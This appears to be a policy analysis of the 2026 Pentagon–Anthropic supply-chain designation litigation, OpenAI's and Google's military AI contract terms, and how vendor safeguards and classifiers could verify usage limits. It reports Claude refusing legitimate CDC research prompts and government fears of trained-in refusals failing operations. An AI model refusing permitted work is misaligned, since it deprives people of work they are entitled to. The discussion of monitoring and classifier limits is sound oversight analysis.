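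The war with Iran began within days of the breakdown. In its report on the conflict, Fox News said the US military had confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools and had given an assurance that humans made the final decisions. That assurance is directly relevant to the ban on autonomous weapons, but Anthropic had no usage records to check it against.

Anthropic could still ask questions. According to Michael, one of its executives questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while speaking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. Michael said the existing terms clearly permitted the use, and he cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

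Judge Lin, whose order does not name the operation, found that the evidence showed much less. The administrative record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the task's morality or legality, or something else. Michael identified no step Anthropic had taken to stop the use. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

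The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a more serious view in September. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation left the department unsure how the model would perform.

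An executive asking a contractor a question is very different from a company asserting that an operation would break its terms. If the executive was trying to find out whether the Pentagon was respecting the limits, asking was about the only check Anthropic had, and the Pentagon then used the question as evidence against the company. After this episode, a vendor might decide not to ask.

### The California ruling and the abandoned shut-off claim

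Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the March 3 determination, which set out the Pentagon's decision, until March 19, ten days after it sued.

The California case concerned a statute that covers the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or otherwise subverting a national security system. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. She also found that the statute concerns covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

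The government's technical claim changed during the case. On March 17 Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it has no such control and that a deployed model does not change on its own. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael no longer mentioned a shut-off and wrote only about the risk from new versions.

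By the summer, government lawyers were arguing to Judge Lin that Anthropic might secretly train its moral and policy judgements into a future model. They said real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

Future versions are a problem for any buyer, as Wei and Shu's concept of version drift suggests, but the Pentagon was unusually well protected. The version it had tested stayed fixed until the department chose to install a new one. Before each installation, the department and the cloud companies tested the new model with prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests.

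The department had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already used, looking for malicious or unintended intrusions. Judge Lin noted that the government did not claim to have found any wrongdoing.

The government's concern still has some merit, because black-box tests cover only a sample of possible requests. A refusal that depends on a rare combination of words and circumstances might first appear in combat. Judge Lin replied that the government had offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and that many defence suppliers could hide something in an update. Even if both points are correct, the tests could miss a trained-in refusal.

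But the government was best placed to supply the missing evidence, because it had tested Claude Gov on military tasks and could have told the court how often the model refused them. Judge Lin found that the administrative record did not discuss the tests. It contained a four-page risk memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, although the department's regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

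### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. On April 8 three judges declined to suspend this designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk reported that they weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

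On September 25 the same judges upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the company's motive is irrelevant on this reading.

According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It was also not persuaded by the government's continued use of Claude Gov after calling it a risk.

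The majority relied partly on past refusals as evidence that Claude might fail the military. Steptoe says that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 episode at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that government lawyers had also cited in California.

Judge Lin explained that Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts because the agency was using the general commercial model. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and she found no indication that the agency thought anyone had introduced the restrictions maliciously or even carelessly. Anthropic said that, apart from the arguments over usage limits, government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance.

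The CDC episode supports part of the Pentagon's case, because it shows that caution trained into a model or built around it can obstruct legitimate government work that nobody meant to prevent. But the CDC had a different product with stronger safeguards than Claude Gov, and its researchers were presumably asking about disease. Their experience is therefore weak evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse a military task, and it provides no evidence about the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

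The majority could uphold the designation on such evidence without deciding how Claude Gov would behave. According to Steptoe, it asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government had shown that this could happen, but not how likely it was.

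The two courts' descriptions of Anthropic's power also seem to conflict. Judge Lin found that the company could not enforce its usage policy technologically, while Katsas wrote that it was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", as quoted by MeriTalk. They can both be right, because Anthropic cannot block a forbidden use of a model it has already delivered but could train the next one to refuse certain kinds of request. The Pentagon could then find those refusals in testing and reject the model.

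Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to target a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She said that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

Disclosure also makes a restriction easier to audit. A buyer who knows about a restriction can write test prompts for it, negotiate over it or choose another model. A hidden restriction may go unnoticed until it causes a failure. The majority treated a trained restriction as manipulation whatever the vendor's motive, and so gave vendors little legal credit for disclosing one.

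### A refusal leaves a record, compliance does not

Users know immediately when a model refuses a request, and they can save the reply, repeat the request and count how often the model declines. The refusals the CDC received came up in the negotiations between Amodei and Michael and then in both lawsuits, although Anthropic had largely resolved the problem by the time the negotiators discussed it.

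Anthropic could not see whether analysts obeyed a usage limit such as the surveillance ban, so it could neither prove a breach nor show a sceptic that the limit worked. The people Anthropic dealt with could confirm or dispute its public assurance that it had never tried to limit a particular operation, but neither Anthropic nor the public could check whether the Pentagon had stayed within the limits.

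The two sides' remedies were just as uneven. Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic four days after the deadline passed, based on a short memo and some past incidents. If the Pentagon had broken a limit, Anthropic would first have had to learn of it, probably through a leak, as Microsoft did. It would then have had to act through a partner's contract, and it could not have switched off the Pentagon's copy of the model.

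Some of this asymmetry comes from how the Pentagon deployed Claude Gov. A vendor with cleared staff and access to the logs would have some evidence of compliance, and OpenAI says it negotiated that kind of access. But the D.C. Circuit ruling could make technical enforcement legally risky. The majority counted Anthropic's ability to train its limits into Claude as part of the danger, and a vendor that runs and updates its own filters can similarly restrict what the military does. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the statute against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational requirements.

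A purely contractual limit gives a vendor less control over the military than a technical one, but it did not keep Anthropic out of a dispute. The dispute began when the company refused to change its terms, and the refusals at the CDC were cited as supporting evidence. A vendor that wants to keep a limit may now need the Pentagon to agree in advance to both its wording and any technical means of enforcing it.

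### The rehearing petition

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the statute's requirements for notice and a chance to respond, and that the majority had ignored evidence of retaliation.

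Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, in a later 2026 report). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month. Courts rarely grant such petitions, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thought the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improved Anthropic's chances.

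Until the court decides, the designation under the 2018 act remains in force, while Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other one. Contractors still do not know exactly what they have to remove. In October, Steptoe noted that the Pentagon had not posted a formal exclusion order in the government's contracting database, which it must do before applying the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had nevertheless suggested that contractors could not use Anthropic's products on certain systems even for work unrelated to a government contract, which may go further than the act allows.

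## OpenAI and the Pentagon: contract language with safeguards run by the vendor

OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic had refused, but said it had kept Anthropic's two bans. It signed the agreement on February 27, 2026, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and announced three "red lines" the next day: the Pentagon could not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI relies on contract clauses to make these limits binding and on safeguards it runs itself to detect breaches.

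The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*, citing the New York Times, says that Sam Altman contacted the Pentagon's Emil Michael a day after the department gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and that they had a framework within 24 hours. Altman later admitted that the announcement was rushed.

### What an auditor would have to prove

OpenAI published some of the contract's clauses on February 28 and two additional sentences on March 2. OpenAI may hold the requests and answers, but most of the other evidence about a breach would be in the Pentagon's hands:

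| Published wording | What an auditor would have to prove | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "all lawful purposes" | That a use broke the law or a protocol the clause refers to | The Pentagon and government lawyers, whose opinions may be secret |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy "requires human control" | That the model directed a weapon by itself, and that a rule required human control in that case | The Pentagon, in mission records and weapon designs |
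| No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | That monitoring took place and no effective rule restricted it | The Pentagon, in its internal rules, approvals and case files |
| Not "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance | That staff meant to watch Americans and did not just pick up their data along the way | The analysts, and perhaps their case files |
| No "deliberate tracking" through purchased personal data | That the data was bought, that it concerned Americans, and that someone used it to track them on purpose | The Pentagon, though the seller also has a record of the sale |

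The clause permits use for "all lawful purposes" but also requires use to be consistent with "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published text does not identify those protocols. Washington Technology concludes that this wording gives OpenAI no independent right to forbid an otherwise lawful use.

That makes the government's view of the law decisive, at least until a court disagrees. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026), by a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, explains why outsiders may struggle to check that view. The executive branch has never published its legal reasoning for buying Americans' data, even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required a warrant, and no independent court has reviewed the purchases. The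 paper also mentions Justice Department memos from 2001 that approved dragnet surveillance and torture, which the government later withdrew as unsound. An auditor who asked at the time whether the surveillance was lawful would have been told it was.

OpenAI describes its red line on autonomous weapons as a flat ban, but the contract clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* argues that this condition leaves little of the ban. The guest post is by anonymous readers of the blog who consulted a national security law expert. As far as they know, Congress has not regulated autonomous weapons specifically. The main rule is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning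 can differ between weapons and situations.

An auditor with complete logs of a model choosing and attacking a target without supervision might therefore still be unable to prove a breach, because the Pentagon could reply that commanders had exercised appropriate judgement when they set the mission's limits. The clause also requires realistic testing of autonomous systems before deployment. An inspector with access to the test reports could check this more easily, but the reports would show how well a weapon works, not who controls it.

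OpenAI's descriptions of the limit vary. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), Altman first announced a principle of "human responsibility for the use of force", but a commander can be responsible for a weapon that acts alone. In July, OpenAI published principles under which appropriate human judgement "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", provided that people make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the duration. This standard is defensible but looser than a ban on directing autonomous weapons.

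The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same structure. The published clause covers decisions that require human approval under existing authorities. It contains no separate ban on social credit systems.

**"Unconstrained monitoring."** The clause uses the Fourth Amendment, two statutes, Pentagon directives and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence activities, as the standard for monitoring. Almost any official programme has some constraint, if only a rule about who may search a database. Laperruque points out that the government has carried out large-scale surveillance under these same authorities, including collecting Americans' phone records nationwide for a decade under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The National Security Agency (NSA), which OpenAI says its deal excludes, ran the programmes he cites, but they show that a programme can have a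 legal basis and still be very large.

The March sentences address Americans' data more directly, but the phrase "intentionally used" raises the question of intent. Laperruque gives the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1% of those users were American, the military would have obtained sensitive data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. In Kundu (2026), *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to curb mass surveillance*, the political researcher Tyson Brody similarly objects that the government could call the collection incidental and therefore legal.

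Repeated searches for named Americans would be fairly good evidence of intent. Searching a huge dataset that happened to include Americans would be much weaker evidence, even if everyone involved knew it included them.

The same sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman says could either reinforce the ban or make it conditional. She favours the conditional reading because the rest of the deal leaves interpretation to the government. On that reading, an auditor who proved intentional surveillance would still have to show that it was illegal.

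The limit on **purchased data** is probably the strongest of the published surveillance limits, because it may forbid something the law allows. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes an expert who says that US authorities can legally buy commercially available data. Astral Codex Ten warned that AI would make it affordable to search every message in a purchased database and give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score. The post found nothing in the contract to prevent this, but it apparently appeared before OpenAI published the March amendment.

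The amendment may still leave a gap because, according to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has. Astral Codex Ten also recounts that a Director of National Intelligence denied under oath that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The government used "collecting" to mean searching the data and "gathering" to mean acquiring it. An auditor who relied on the ordinary meanings of these words could misunderstand an official denial.

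The contract's ban covers the "use" of purchased data as well as its procurement, which is hard to reconcile with a definition limited to collection. But the published text does not define the tracking and monitoring it bans. Laperruque asks whether the military could use OpenAI's tools to profile people who visited certain websites, or to assess threats before a deployment to a US city. A seller's invoice could prove that the Pentagon bought the data, but it would not show whether such an analysis counted as tracking.

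The exclusion of intelligence agencies looks easier to check, because OpenAI or the cloud host could compare account lists with the agencies' staff. But this comparison would miss an intelligence officer on a joint task force who shared an approved unit's access or asked a colleague in that unit to run a request.

### Whether the contract fixes today's law

OpenAI says the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by changing its own policies, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". If so, an auditor could use a fixed text and ignore later revisions. The contract would also be stricter than the law if Congress or the Pentagon later relaxed the rules.

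The published text cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023. Washington Technology says the date suggests that the parties meant that specific edition, but that the full contract would have to confirm it. The parties could have written, for example, that the directive applies "as in effect on" a certain day.

But the date is in the sentence about testing weapons, while the sentence about human control refers only to an undated "Department policy". Even if the 2023 directive is fixed for the whole contract, the published wording preserves a duty to test more clearly than a duty to keep a human in control. The years in the names of the surveillance statutes also do not show which version applies, since they are the years in which Congress passed them. Reading the reference to FISA as the 1978 version would exclude the warrantless surveillance programme that Congress added in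 2008, and OpenAI has not suggested that reading.

Astral Codex Ten adds that the opening permission covers "all lawful purposes" without fixing a date for what counts as lawful, and that later clauses do not automatically override it. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships replied to critics that the company had intended "lawful" to mean lawful at signing, and another senior OpenAI executive said something similar. The lawyer the anonymous writers consulted considered this reading highly non-standard and doubted that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed.

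OpenAI's intention would matter more if the Pentagon had publicly agreed with it. Without the relevant clause, OpenAI's claim is plausible for the dated directive but doubtful for the surveillance laws. Even a successful freeze would preserve only the wording. Tillipman notes that the two sides agree on what the law requires only until the government changes its interpretation. Government lawyers could therefore broaden the permitted uses in a secret opinion without changing the contract or the law.

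### The safeguards OpenAI runs

The deal's technical safeguards have to compensate for these weaknesses. Besides running its own classifiers and keeping the models in the cloud, OpenAI says it will not supply models with their "guardrails off" or without safety training. Its security-cleared engineers help the government use the service, and cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop".

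That phrase often describes a person who must approve an action or can stop it. OpenAI says its researchers will help improve the systems over time, which suggests a role closer to maintenance. The legal expert Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical that the Pentagon would meaningfully involve OpenAI's staff in sensitive work. OpenAI has not published how many staff have access, what they can see, or whether any can stop a request.

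Reuters (2026) reported on March 17 that OpenAI would sell its models to defence agencies through Amazon's cloud unit, for classified and unclassified work, in support of the Pentagon deal. Washington Technology's earlier analysis had assumed that OpenAI deployed only on its own infrastructure. If Amazon hosts the classified service, OpenAI may need a separate agreement with Amazon, as well as the Pentagon's permission, to see requests and classifier results. Amazon's ordinary Bedrock service keeps vendors out of customers' logs, but its classified service may work differently.

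OpenAI can update its classifiers when users find a way around them, but an auditor would then need each version, its installation date and its threshold for raising a flag.

### If the safety stack blocks a lawful request

The published clauses allow use for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI says it has full discretion over its safeguards. Washington Technology asks which prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful use. That depends on contract language that neither side has released.

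In its January 2026 AI strategy memo, the Pentagon told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The department also sought models with "minimal refusal rates" in a document obtained by The Intercept (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026), although the Pentagon and OpenAI both say their final contract omits that phrase.

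Altman seemed to think the government would accept the safeguards to get a good product. According to Tillipman, he told employees that he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for officials to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, presumably Elon Musk's xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Even if OpenAI has a contractual right to keep a strict filter, it could lose the government's business to a rival with a looser one if it uses that right.

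Tillipman (2026) argues that OpenAI's control of the architecture could restrict the Pentagon more than the express terms Anthropic wanted. That would be true if OpenAI can block lawful uses and the Pentagon cannot override it. Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak has suggested the company's safeguards can do this. It calls it odd that OpenAI had not published the clause granting such an important right. If the Pentagon can override the safeguards, OpenAI would have only the published clauses and whatever its monitoring reveals.

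### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its red lines?

OpenAI can probably verify some technical facts itself, such as whether it has given the Pentagon a copy of a model to install elsewhere.

Classifiers could find evidence of a possible breach of the surveillance limits, but they could not show that no breach had occurred, because a request may not reveal its purpose. An analyst could also copy a harmless-looking answer into another system and use it for a forbidden purpose. To rule out misuse, OpenAI would need access to case files and other military systems, which it has not claimed to have.

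In August, OpenAI stated that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". It said that authorised agencies and oversight bodies should decide whether government conduct is lawful. This does not contradict the claim of independent verification, because a company can monitor its own product without overseeing the government. But the surveillance clauses refer to the law at nearly every point, so if OpenAI leaves legal judgements to the government, it can verify only that the Pentagon has kept to the government's own interpretation of the law.

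### Cloud-only deployment and autonomous weapons

OpenAI claims that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This has some practical basis, because a drone that depends on a distant data centre may lose its connection or receive instructions too late, and an enemy can jam the signal.

These problems make cloud control less reliable, but not impossible. Astral Codex Ten points out that people already steer drones remotely, and that an AI system in the cloud could do the same. A slower weapon, or one operating where communications are good, might tolerate the delay. OpenAI's July principles also define the weapons of concern as those that identify, select and engage targets without appropriate human authorisation, a definition that could apply wherever the model runs.

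A model could also contribute to an attack without steering a weapon. A model running in a data centre could rank possible targets and send the list to an officer, who approves each one after a glance. Laperruque cites accounts that personnel using Israel's Lavender system spent less than a minute reviewing each AI-generated target, and that one of them described the human role as a "stamp of approval". Under a narrow reading of OpenAI's clause, such a model would not "independently direct" a weapon. An auditor could measure how long officers took to review each target and how often they rejected one, but the Pentagon would hold the records needed to do so.

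The cloud restriction is still useful because it keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons that must work without a connection. Someone with access to installation records could check whether it has been followed. However, the restriction does not rule out other roles for the models in autonomous weapons.

### A worked example: 10 million requests

The following figures are invented. Suppose Pentagon users send 10 million requests in a year and 100 of them are forbidden. A classifier catches 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

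| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Permitted requests | About 10,000 | About 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

The classifier misses only one forbidden request, but about 99% of its flags are false alarms. Permitted requests far outnumber forbidden ones, and even a very small error rate across almost 10 million of them produces many false flags.

At ten minutes per flag, the review would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about 42 forty-hour weeks. One or two people with the right clearances and enough legal knowledge could manage that, but they would also need to find out why each user had made the request, which could take far longer than ten minutes. OpenAI would have to cut the false-flag rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000, for half the flags to be genuine.

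Limits that depend on a request's purpose make the problem worse. Suppose 50,000 of the permitted requests ask for summaries of foreigners' movements and are indistinguishable from the 100 forbidden requests about Americans. A classifier that catches 99% of the forbidden requests would also flag about 49,500 of these lawful ones. Ordinary false alarms would bring the total to nearly 60,000 flags, and about one in 600 would be for a forbidden request. Information about the person's nationality or the legal authority for the search could help distinguish some of the lawful requests from the forbidden ones, but OpenAI would need the Pentagon to supply it.

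OpenAI could avoid the review by having the classifier block requests automatically, but the classifier would then refuse about 10,000 permitted requests in the first version of the example and nearly 60,000 in the second. The Pentagon could fairly object that such an inaccurate filter interfered with lawful operations. It would have less reason to object to silent flags, but these would not stop a forbidden use before it happened.

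### Who may read a flagged request

Someone has to read the 10,099 flagged requests in the first version of the example. On a classified network, that person needs a security clearance and permission to see the particular material. OpenAI has researchers with clearances, but it has not said whether they may open flagged requests, see who sent them or question the sender.

If only Pentagon staff can read the flags from OpenAI's classifier, the department is using the classifier to check itself. That could still be useful, especially if an office independent of the analysts read the flags, but it would not be independent verification by OpenAI.

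If cleared OpenAI staff can read them, they may find a serious breach and be unable to describe it to the executives who would have to act. The company could arrange for some senior leaders to hold clearances too, but those leaders might still be unable to tell the board, other employees or the public why they wanted to end the contract. Microsoft's investigators could at least report to headquarters on the business records they had examined.

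Through its August oversight initiative, OpenAI is offering government oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits. It also plans to test tools that help reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind government decisions. The participating institutions will control the evidence and findings, which will be "available only to authorized government officials". OpenAI has not said that any of these tools will cover its Pentagon service. If any do, trained reviewers with access to case files could judge an analyst's purpose better than OpenAI could, but the public would still have to trust the reviewers.

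The Decoder reports that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who supported the March amendment, wrote that safety should not rest on trust in AI companies or intelligence agencies, and called for democratic safeguards before those agencies get access.

### Termination as the remedy

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon broke its terms. Washington Technology notes that the company has not disclosed how much notice it would have to give, whether the Pentagon could first correct the breach, or how the parties would resolve a dispute. If the Pentagon could correct a breach first, it could keep the contract by stopping a forbidden use after OpenAI discovered it.

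The Intercept reports that the February deal expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement, which was an other transaction agreement. If the classified deployment has the same form, as seems likely, OpenAI's only recourse in a dispute is whatever process it negotiated.

OpenAI has a practical advantage over Anthropic, which could not switch off the models it had delivered. OpenAI provides a cloud service, which works only while OpenAI keeps running it. Tillipman thinks the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removed the risk of a vendor disabling a system during an operation. But a service that OpenAI runs should be technically easier to interrupt than a model under the Pentagon's control, so if the Pentagon felt safer with OpenAI, the reason was probably the terms of the deal and the company's attitude.

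OpenAI would have strong reasons to hesitate before terminating the contract, since doing so would also end permitted uses and troops might have come to depend on the service. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the model until it found a replacement. OpenAI might face the same response. It would also have to defend its decision in public without revealing the classified evidence.

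Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk would make OpenAI more cautious. But if OpenAI lost the Pentagon as a customer, it would not necessarily lose all its government business. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a new discount agreement for other government customers on October 27. Anthropic says around 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude.

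It would still shut OpenAI out of a market the company is working to enter. In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, to advise on national security. *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role* (Vipers) describes the appointment as part of a push to secure government contracts and shape policy on military AI.

Altman has said he would rather go to jail than follow an unconstitutional order, according to Kundu. But a plainly unconstitutional order is the easiest case. A vendor is more likely to face a disputed programme that government lawyers have approved and that its own staff can only partly see. OpenAI's July principles set a high threshold even for voluntary action. "Sustained or systemic misalignment" with a partner may lead the company to narrow, suspend or end the partnership, which implies that a single breach might not.

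Blocking only the disputed type of request would be a more credible response than ending the service. OpenAI could do this by updating a classifier, if it can recognise those requests and the Pentagon has no right to override the block. The safety stack could then be a remedy as well as a source of evidence, but only if the unpublished part of the contract allows it.

### Changes since March

OpenAI has published no changes to the contract language since the March 2 amendment. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (July 8, 2026), OpenAI said its new principles covered its existing Pentagon work and were consistent with the contract. David Kris, a national security expert, had helped with the process and given his independent judgement. OpenAI again listed the three red lines as "contractual restrictions", without the conditions in the published clauses.

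OpenAI expects how it applies these principles to change over time. It plans to build "case law" from its decisions about particular government uses and to share those precedents within the company, but it has not promised to publish them. Outsiders could therefore read the principles without learning how OpenAI had applied them to a disputed use.

OpenAI also said in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and its own officials, which might have settled some of these questions. In July, OpenAI said it supported legislation on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses. On November 26, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeated the July wording of the restrictions and asked which military uses OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate.

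## Google and the open-weight suppliers: deals with less vendor control

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to run their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and a startup called Reflection. Oracle joined a few hours later. Anthropic, which the department had excluded in March, was not on the list. Google reportedly accepted weaker terms than those OpenAI published. NVIDIA and Reflection make models that a customer can copy and alter.

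### What is public about the May agreements

On permitted use, the War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, says only that the companies will deploy their systems "for lawful operational use". The announcement covers networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon released no contract text, prices or start dates.

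A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies already had contracts and others were still finalising the details. OpenAI said its agreement was the one it had already announced. According to TechSpot, Reflection's spokeswoman called its deal a "shared understanding" and a "first step", so the startup may not yet have had a full contract.

Most other claims about the terms are hard to check. An unnamed person told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsmax, that one company's agreement calls for human oversight when AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously on a mission, and requires uses consistent with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The story does not name the company. Fortune (2026) reported that NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to "any lawful purpose". In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth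 Warren (2026) wrote that the department had given Congress no details beyond the permission for lawful operational use. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms.

How much "lawful" excludes is disputed. According to TechSpot, the department has said that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons would be illegal and has urged companies to trust its oversight. Warren, citing the Congressional Research Service, writes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. If she is right, an auditor would need a clause beyond the announced wording to object to such a weapon.

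### Google's reported terms

Google signed its classified deal on April 27, four days before the announcement. Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official confirmed the deal to Bloomberg and that Google said it had amended an existing contract.

The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* summarises a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited a person familiar with the matter. Under the reported terms, the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract describes the system as "not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight". It gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Google must also help the government adjust the models' safety filters on request.

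Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed "all lawful use" with its own source, but the limits on surveillance and weapons, Google's lack of a veto and the adjustable filters all seem to rest on The Information's report. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained publicly that Google "can't veto usage", but he may have been relying on the same report.

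*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that Google did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contracts. The files The Intercept had obtained by September were not enough to check the reported contract wording, because the government had not yet produced Google's classified-network documents. The wording is probably accurate, since it is specific and nothing public contradicts it, but an auditor would need the contract itself.

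Google may have wanted firmer limits. *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026) relayed reports on April 16 that the company had proposed barring domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons "without a human in the loop". If both accounts are right, the final wording, "without appropriate human oversight", is looser. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says "appropriate human oversight" doesn't necessarily put a person between identifying a target and giving the order to fire. The final wording is also ambiguous, since the oversight condition could apply to surveillance as well as to weapons, in which case the clause would not even discourage mass surveillance that had a supervisor.

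### "Is not intended for" and "shall not be used for"

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Information that the phrase "is not intended for, and should not be used for" has no legal weight. In his view, it signals that a use would be unwelcome but does not make that use a breach of contract.

Suppose an inspector with full access finds that analysts used Gemini, Google's model, to track 10,000 Americans through purchased location data, and that government lawyers had approved it. If the contract says the system "shall not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, the inspector could report a breach, provided that 10,000 people count as "mass". If it says the system "is not intended for" that use, the inspector could report only that the Pentagon had used the product outside its described purpose, however strong the evidence, because that wording imposes no duty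 on the user. "Should not" is closer to an instruction, but lawyers usually read "should" in a contract as advice and "shall" as a command.

In OpenAI's surveillance clause, "intentionally" refers to what the analysts meant to do, whereas "intended" in Google's sentence describes the product. On Bullock's reading, even an analyst's admission of intent would therefore not establish a breach of Google's terms.

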